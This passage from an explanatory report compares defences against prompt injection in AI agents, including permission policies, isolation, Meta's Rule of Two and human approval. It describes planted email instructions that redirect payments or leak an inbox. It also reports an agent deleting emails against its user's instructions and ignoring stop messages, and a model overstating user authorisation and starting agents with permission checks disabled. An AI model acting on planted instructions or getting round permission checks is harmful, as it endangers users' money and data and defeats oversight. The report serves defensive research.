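| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing, automatic |
| Recent mail, including a planted instruction to send the inbox to an outsider | Allow sending email | Expansion, the approver can refuse |

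The first and third changes show why approval is difficult. Both come from the text of an email, and the solver can only report that each would give the agent new powers, so someone still has to decide which one the user would want.

In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every expansion, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver has no effect when every expansion is approved, so this result depended on the model writing sensible policies and doesn't measure how much the solver's guarantee adds.

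*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because a language model helps to update those policies. The solver partly addresses the second problem, provided that someone refuses harmful expansions. But if the initial policy is too broad, the solver won't correct it. A company can reduce this risk by adding fixed prohibitions that the model's policies can't override.

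Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. They leave attacks on the agent's written answers outside Progent's scope too, and they assume that the user is honest.

### How well do rules in the prompt work?

The company could put the mail assistant's policy in the system prompt instead, which is easier than changing the payment program.

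Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested prompt rules on agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They put the user's task in brackets and told the model to follow only the instructions inside them. A reminder followed the output of every command. These are the average attack success rates for five models:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Prompt rule with reminders | 14.3% |
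| Labels around outside text, with a warning | 25.7% |
| Rewriting outside text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Filter using Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Filter using Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The prompt rule worked best, but about one attack in seven still succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which undefended agents were especially vulnerable, so the reduction would probably be smaller on other tasks. Across the full benchmark of 40 tasks and 19 models, the attack success rate without a defense was 19.6%. The comparison is also inexact because some models were tested on ten tasks without a defense but on only seven of those tasks with the prompt rule.

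The prompt rule's effect on usefulness varied greatly between models. Under attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks with the rule, while Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer.

Prompt rules have also produced uneven results against direct manipulation. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, added safety rules to the system prompts of six small models. Attacks almost never succeeded on two models but worked about 39% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. The undefended models faced different, easier prompts, so these figures don't show how much the rules helped.

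Enforced rules did worse than prompt rules in *INFUSE*, which seems surprising. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent to their agents and compared each model with and without it:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, adapted Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 6.0% |
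| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded |

The original Progent checks structured tool calls, such as "send email" with the recipient in a separate field. The agents in *INFUSE* had a single tool that could run any command, so the version of Progent adapted for them had to determine what each command would do. It evidently blocked a lot of legitimate work without stopping the attacks.

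The scoring may also explain part of the result. A language model read the record of each run and counted an agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal, so the count may include attempts that the software blocked. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptation.

They also repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding products that give the model structured tools, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably have appeared in any repeat, because the test included only attacks that had worked the first time. The products also differ from the original agent in ways other than their tools. Still, the drop shows that a success rate for a model in one system may not apply to the same model in another.

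### How agents lose their rules

A rule in the context can also disappear during compaction, when software replaces part of a long history with a model's summary.

The best-known case dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until told. It began deleting emails without her approval. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

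Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, also reports that the inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. But this explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her.

Controlled experiments make the explanation plausible. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models with nine rules, including a ban on emailing outsiders and a $100 spending limit. The models never broke a rule while the full history was in view. After compaction replaced the history with a summary, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped the rule.

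Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. One model broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summary but in 53% when it used another model's. Chen also found that planted text could cause the summarising model to leave out a rule, so an attacker could bring about the omission deliberately.

Summaries seem especially likely to omit prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

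Whether a rule survives when the context is shortened probably depends more on whether the shortening affects the messages that contain the rule than on whether a model rewrites the context. The experiments with sliding windows showed that deleting old turns can remove a rule without any rewriting. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests instead that rules disappear because a model rewrites the context, not because the context gets shorter. Part of its evidence is that agents solved as many coding tasks when software replaced old tool results with placeholders as when a model summarised the history, but that test didn't measure whether rules survived.

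One solution is to keep the rules where compaction doesn't reach them. In a test with three models, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the software preserved, but an increase of 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message. Copying the rule back after each compaction also kept violations at 0% in the main experiment and took about 47 tokens, though Chen found that this method failed under other conditions.

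A model may also follow a rule less reliably after compaction even if the rule's text survives. A reply in *CRITICAL*, a 2026 thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, calls this a known issue and says the rules stay in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues modelled an email experiment on Yue's case. When the first message after compaction repeated the ban on deleting emails, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder.

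If Yue's agent had used a credential that could read emails but not delete them, the inbox would have been safe no matter what the summary left out.

### A fixed menu or a fixed plan

Developers can also restrict when the model may choose an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two designs that prevent outside text from adding tool calls.

In the action-selector design, the model responds to the user's request by choosing one or more actions from a fixed list. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might be able to show a link to the latest order or open the page for changing a password. The software carries out the chosen action but never returns the result to the model, so instructions hidden in the result can't affect what the model does next.

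This is very secure against planted text, but it rules out most of the mail assistant's work. The assistant could display this week's invoices but couldn't read them to write a summary. A dishonest user can still influence which item the model picks and any values it fills in, so every item on the menu has to be safe for every user.

Plan-then-execute lets the model read tool results, but only after it has fixed its list of tool calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A planted instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the boss's address, which is already in the plan. But it can change the text of the email, as it could in CaMeL without a policy on the email's contents.

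| Design | What planted text can still change | What a dishonest user can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Choices and values within the permitted calls, and the agent's written answers | The policy for the task, within the company's fixed rules |
| Action-selector | What the user sees in the results | The menu item and any values it needs |
| Plan-then-execute | Values that the plan leaves open, such as the body of an email | The whole plan |

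For the twelve invoices, a fixed plan would leave the account numbers open, so the company would still need the approved supplier list.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for deciding when an agent needs more restrictions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

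- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

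Meta illustrates the rule with an email agent that an attacker wants to use to steal private messages. Its developer could remove any one of the properties:

| Property removed | How the email agent changes |
|---|---|
| A | It reads messages only from trusted senders |
| B | It works in a test environment without real data |
| C | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

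An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal systems. Text that an attacker planted on a web page might still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

The mail assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' invoices, sees the company's finances and drafts payments. The company could have one session read the invoices and a fresh one draft the payments. This helps only if software checks what passes between the two, because the second session needs the amounts and account numbers, which came from outsiders.

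Willison objects, in a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, that combining A and C can cause harm even without access to private data. An agent that reads public comments and can edit a website might be manipulated into deleting pages. Meta's wording partly answers this, because B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. If the website counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. But the rule then depends on the company recognising which systems are sensitive, which makes it less simple than it first appears.

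A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that "change state" should include changes to an agent's own memory if the agent keeps notes. Otherwise, an agent could save a false account number in a session with A and B, then send money to that account in a later session with B and C, even though each session seemed to follow the rule. The operator could close this gap by treating any note that came from an outsider as untrustworthy input.

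Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or false information in its answers, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading the warning. Meta also accepts that supervision is awkward for agents that work in the background.

Block's *Agent Guardrails and Controls* proposes a way to restrict tool calls without constant supervision. Once a tool has returned a result, the agent's software treats any further tool call as a possible response to that result and blocks it unless somebody has authorised that tool to follow the earlier one. When the user sends another message, the software removes the old tool results from the context.

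For the mail assistant, the company would have to authorise sequences such as searching the inbox and then opening a message. Block described the design before testing it and acknowledges that planted text could still make the agent repeat an instruction in its own reply, which stays in the context after the tool results are removed.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A check on each call can miss harm caused by a combination of calls. Suppose the mail assistant may pay only approved suppliers but may also edit the supplier list. A planted instruction could make the assistant add the attacker's account to the list and then pay that account. Both calls follow the rules, so the payment rule protects the company only if the assistant can't change the list.

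Amounts can add up in the same way. A dishonest supplier on the approved list might send five invoices for 4,800 euros each. Every payment is below the 5,000-euro limit, but together they total 24,000 euros, so the daily limit of 20,000 euros would stop the fifth.

It would do so only if the software counted all the payments together. Suppose somebody runs three sessions of the assistant at once:

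| What the software counts | Most that three sessions can pay in a day |
|---|---|
| Each payment separately | No maximum |
| The total in each session | 60,000 euros |
| The total across all sessions | 20,000 euros |

Even a shared total can fail if sessions check it at the same moment. If the total is 15,000 euros and two sessions each try to pay 4,800, both may calculate a new total of 19,800 and go ahead, bringing the real total to 24,600. The payment program has to check the limit and reserve the money in one operation, so that the second session's check includes the first payment.

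Progent's rules check the values in a single tool call, so they can't keep this total. The system could lower the permitted amount after each payment, which would count as a narrowing, but the change wouldn't apply to a parallel session with its own policy. Keeping the total in the payment program is safer because that program handles every payment.

Information is harder to count than money. The assistant might send one recipient a list of employee numbers and names, and later a list of employee numbers and salaries. Either list might be acceptable alone, but together they reveal what each person earns. To catch this, the software would need a record of what the recipient had already received and a list of which facts must not be combined.

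### How reliable is human approval?

Human approval can catch cases that a written policy didn't foresee, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who could keep asking eventually got a harmful action approved. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a careless user who accepts every request.

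The invoice task takes about 25 tool calls, and a bookkeeper who had to approve all of them would probably stop reading the requests after the first few. With the policy above, the software could accept the eleven payments to known accounts and ask only about the twelfth. That request would stand out, and the bookkeeper would have time to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

Goldman quotes Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, as saying that most people either trust agents too much or check every output. Whitehead recommends deciding in advance which work to delegate fully, which needs a quick review and which people should do themselves. The company might let the mail assistant search on its own, have staff briefly review its summaries, and allow only staff to change the supplier list.

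The system also has to enforce approval requirements. Yue had told the agent to wait for confirmation, but nothing in the email system required it to wait. Her messages telling it to stop were just more input to the model. A working stop button would cut off the agent's access to its tools regardless of the model's output.

If the manipulated model writes the approval request, it can mislead the reviewer. It might describe the twelfth payment as a routine change of bank details. Ordinary software should instead show the actual amount and account number, and a notice that the company has never paid this account before.

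## How much protection survives an attacker who adapts, and what does it cost?

Defences that depend on a model recognising an attack lose most of their protection when attackers adapt to them. AgentSys, which keeps untrusted text away from the agent that makes the decisions, kept much more of its protection in a smaller test, though the success rate of attacks in banking tasks more than doubled. Separating or restricting the agent multiplies token use by about three to seven, and in some systems it also cuts the number of ordinary tasks completed by more than half. Newer models resist planted instructions much better without added defences, which weakens the case for isolation with these drawbacks but not for simple limits on payments.

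### Seven other defences compared with AgentSys

Wen and colleagues ran AgentSys and ten existing defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. These are the results for AgentSys and seven of the others:

| Defence | Main idea | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Tool filter | Gives the agent only the tools the request seems to need | 61.53% | 50.72% | 8.34% |
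| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or as an injection | 43.33% | 16.38% | 0.85% |
| MELON | Re-runs the agent with the user's request masked | 57.61% | 17.36% | 0.89% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 63.42% | 47.04% | 7.17% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then has a validator check further tool calls | 58.48% | 47.91% | 1.29% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program before reading any data | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0% |
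| IsolateGPT | Runs each application in its own sandbox | 6.25% | 6.39% | 0% |
| AgentSys | Has separate workers read tool results | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys and ran the recent competing systems from their published code. Comparisons like this tend to favour the developers' own system, because they usually know best how to set it up. The team also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and tested every defence against the same standard attack without adapting it to any of them.

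The undefended agent and AgentSys don't seem to have faced the same number of attacks. In the workspace setting, the undefended agent's rate of 17.92% matches 43 of 240 cases and AgentSys's rate of 0.36% matches 2 of 560, and neither rate is possible with the other total. The first figure therefore probably comes from AgentDojo's original set of 629 cases and the second from the later set of more than 900. The different test sets can't explain a drop from 30.66% to 0.78%, but they are a reason to ignore differences as small as the one between AgentSys and PIGuard.

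IsolateGPT's 0% attack success rate is weak evidence of protection, because an agent that completes 6% of its tasks can hardly do anything for an attacker either. PIGuard and MELON stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed only about one task in six while under attack, probably because a detector that finds an injection stops the work or discards the result. An attacker who can't steal from the bookkeeper's company could still hold up its payments by sending an email that sets off the detector.

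Results also depend on the test. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, AgentSys let through 4.25% of attacks with the same model.

### What do the defences cost?

Wen and colleagues also counted tokens and combined security and usefulness into one score:

score = benign utility × (100 − attack success rate) / 100

| Defence | Total tokens | Compared with no defence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
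| None | 0.82 million | 1.0 times | 44.06 |
| DRIFT | 2.37 million | 2.9 times | 57.73 |
| Progent | 2.60 million | 3.2 times | 58.87 |
| AgentSys | 3.25 million | 4.0 times | 63.86 |
| CaMeL | 6.09 million | 7.4 times | 29.97 |

AgentSys has the best score, but the formula isn't a good guide to what a company should buy because it gives roughly equal weight to a lost task and a successful theft. It ranks CaMeL below an agent with no defence, which obeyed three in ten planted instructions. Few companies would let such an agent make payments. The formula also ranks Progent above DRIFT, although DRIFT let through fewer than a fifth as many attacks.

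Over the whole test, AgentSys used 2.43 million more tokens than the undefended agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the extra tokens would cost between $19 and $97, although a different model would use a different number of tokens. Unfinished tasks probably cost more, since an employee has to do them instead.

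Some defences reduce performance on long tasks more than others. Tasks with more than three tool calls contributed 24.6 percentage points to AgentSys's benign utility and 19.1 to the undefended agent's. The contributions work out at about 20.3 points for Progent and 16.4 for DRIFT. The invoice job takes about 25 calls, so a company considering DRIFT for that job should test it on jobs of that length rather than rely on the average.

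### Why did CaMeL complete so few tasks?

CaMeL scored 29.97%, less than half the undefended agent's 63.54%. Wen and colleagues attribute the low score to CaMeL's rigid execution paths, which is consistent with the early-planning failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

But CaMeL did much better in the tests by Garby and colleagues before they turned on its policies. Turning them on almost halved the number of completed tasks, so the policies alone could account for a gap of this size. Wen and colleagues don't specify which policies they used.

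The model probably matters as well. Writing the whole program in advance is hard for GPT-4o-mini, and in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues the strongest models lost less performance than average. The 29.97% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance a company using a current model would lose with CaMeL, though the loss would still be substantial.

### Why does a fixed set of attacks overstate protection?

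A fixed test set contains attacks written without knowledge of the defence. A developer can train a filter on these attacks, or adjust a prompt until they stop working, and then report an attack success rate near zero. That rate doesn't cover the new attacks that someone who studies the finished defence will write.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

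- **Prompting:** the developer adds instructions, marks outside text or repeats the user's request.
- **Training:** the developer trains the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering:** a separate model looks for attacks in the text.
- **Secret knowledge:** the system runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test isolation, information-flow control or permission systems, so their results include nothing on AgentSys, CaMeL or Progent. They did test PIGuard and MELON, the two detectors that let through less than 1% of attacks in the comparison by Wen and colleagues:

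| Detector | Standard attack (Wen and colleagues) | Adaptive attack (Nasr and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.85% | 71% |
| MELON | 0.89% | 95% |

The agents ran on different models, so not all of the increase is due to adaptation. Against MELON, the automated attacker reached 76% even before Nasr and colleagues told it anything about the defence. This suggests that much of the attacker's success comes from persistence, and that knowing the design adds to it.

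Human attackers did better than automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively succeeded every time, while one automated method succeeded 69% of the time. Testing only with automated attacks can therefore overstate how well a defence works.

These tests are deliberately harsh. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. In the attacks on filters, their software also had access to each filter's confidence score. The sender of the poisoned invoice wouldn't have that score, though a determined one might obtain a copy of the filter and practise on it. Most injections that researchers have found on the public web are unsophisticated, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such attacks.

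### AgentSys against an attacker who knows the design

Wen and colleagues tried two stronger attacks on AgentSys, again with GPT-4o-mini. They wrote one by hand, aiming it at the values that workers pass back to the main agent. For the other, a language model revised the injections after each failure, using a published method called PAIR. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Wen and colleagues report:

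| Setting | Cases | Standard attack | Attack written for AgentSys | Automatically revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 4 (2.78%) | 8 (5.56%) | 10 (6.94%) |
| Slack | 105 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.95%) |
| Travel | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workspace | 560 | 2 (0.36%) | 1 (0.18%) | 2 (0.36%) |
| Average of the four settings | | 0.78% | 1.43% | 2.06% |

The average success rate stays low, but almost all the successful attacks were in banking, where 6.94% of revised attacks worked, or about one in 14. That figure is more relevant than the average for a company that wants its assistant to prepare payments. Wen and colleagues emphasise that the revised attack succeeded over 93% less often than the standard attack did against the undefended agent. In banking the reduction was about 80%, from 34.03% to 6.94%. Both comparisons may understate the protection AgentSys gives, because revised attacks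 would probably also have succeeded more often than standard ones against the undefended agent.

This is better evidence than most defences have, but it doesn't meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues propose. PAIR is a general method for finding attacks, and they criticise researchers for running such methods on small budgets without adapting them to the defence. AgentSys also didn't face hundreds of human attackers. Ordinary software enforces its separation of contexts, so that separation would survive a better attack. But such an attack might still corrupt the values that cross between contexts, or get a worker's malicious tool call past the model that validates it.

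### How well do the newest models resist?

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The security company Gray Swan ran the test, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public contests. The figures show how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
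|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no safeguards specifically against injection, but their general safety filters were on. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, those filters redirected the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference, since attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

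This is still a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan chose ones that worked on several of the models in its contests. Anthropic explains that those models tend to score worse because people tailored attacks to them, so it reports only on models that weren't in the contests. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means nobody had tailored these attacks to Fable 5.1.

Earlier results show how quickly such figures can go out of date. The Decoder reported attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. In the September test, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then. The filters that hand requests to older models were also on for the first time, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

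OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to act as the attacker. In the August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6 were 3.32% and 2.94%. These rates are averages over individual attempts, so an attacker with 15 attempts would probably do better. They can't be used to judge whether OpenAI's models are weaker than Anthropic's, because the attacks and tasks were different.

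Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the figures for Fable 5.1 no longer describe its newest model.

The number of attempts and the type of task can matter as much as the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that no attack worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

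Fable 5.1 is also most vulnerable when it operates a screen, though the weakness is much smaller. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used ordinary tools. The mail assistant uses ordinary tools, the safest of the three arrangements.

### Do better models make external restrictions unnecessary?

Better models make some restrictions harder to justify. In AgentDojo's workspace setting, which is closest to the mail assistant's work, no attack succeeded even when GPT-5.1 had no defence. Adding AgentSys's isolation in that setting lowered benign utility from 82.5% to 70.0% without making the agent safer, as one attack in 560 succeeded.

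Across all four settings, AgentSys lowered GPT-5.1's attack success rate by 3.51 percentage points and its benign utility by 9.88. A rough calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, *L* the loss from a successful attack, and *V* the value of a completed task. If attacks are rare, isolation pays when

q × 0.0351 × L > 0.0988 × V

If one task in 1,000 meets an attack and a completed task is worth $10, the defense would be worth its cost only if a successful attack caused a loss of more than about $28,000. A single $88,000 invoice, like those in the October 2026 phishing campaign, would exceed that. The threshold would be lower if an attacker succeeded more often than AgentDojo's standard attack does.

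A company can often avoid this trade-off with a narrower restriction. An approved supplier list, for example, blocks the attacker's account without making the assistant worse at reading or summarising. It also protects against false data, which Choi and colleagues found newer models handle much less well than planted instructions.

A model that resists manipulation by strangers may still give in to its users. According to Anthropic, the model behind Fable 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. When working as an agent without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. A dishonest bookkeeper who claims that the director has approved a payment might therefore get further with a newer model.

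Capable agents can also get around restrictions with no attacker involved. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. The model was trying to complete the user's task, and these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. They are still a good reason to put the payment limit in a program that the agent can't reconfigure.

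Developers don't treat low attack success rates in tests as proof of safety. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Even when the average attack success rate is very low, a few emails can still work on most assistants, because the assistants all use the same model. An attacker who found one of those emails could send it to every inbox.

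### Why can't operators multiply the failure rates of several layers?

Suppose the company puts two filters in front of the mail assistant, and each misses 10% of attacks. It is tempting to conclude that together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

The last term is the share of attacks that B misses among those that have already passed A. It equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 attacks, the result could be any of these:

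| How the mistakes overlap | Attacks that pass both filters |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 |
| B misses half of the attacks that A misses | 50 |
| Both miss exactly the same attacks | 100 |

Filters often make similar mistakes because developers build them in similar ways. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers with the same basic design, trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. An attack that looks like routine business can get past all of them. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

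The calculation is even less useful against an adaptive attacker. The figure of 10, 50 or 100 applies to a fixed collection of attacks, most of which fail. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that passes both filters, and can then reuse it. The combined miss rate for that attacker is then close to 100%, whatever the average was.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate defences can underestimate how many attacks get past them combined. In AgentSys, the validator and sanitiser without isolation let through 8.62% of attacks, and isolation alone let through 2.19%. Multiplying these gives 0.19%, but the full system let through 0.78%, about four times as many.

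Most of that gap comes from a different mistake. Even with no defence, only 30.66% of the attacks worked, so both rates already include the model's own resistance, and multiplying them counts it twice. The corrected estimate is

8.62% × 2.19% / 30.66% ≈ 0.62%

That is close to the actual 0.78%. One extra success in banking would add 0.17 percentage points to the average, enough to account for the difference. The layers' failures therefore looked almost unrelated under the standard attack. Wen and colleagues didn't repeat this breakdown with adaptive attacks, which are the most likely to exploit a shared weakness.

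Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, also combines two layers, one that checks tool results for injections before the model acts on them and one that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both "independently". The combination is sensible because an attack with disguised wording may still lead to an obviously harmful action. But some attacks look ordinary at both points, such as a polite note about new bank details that leads to a routine-looking payment.

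For the mail assistant, where each check gets its information matters more than how many checks there are. A filter, a worker that extracts the account number and a bookkeeper who compares the draft with the invoice all depend on the same email. If the email is false, all three can approve the payment while working as they normally do. Checking the supplier list or calling a number the company already had doesn't depend on anything the sender wrote.
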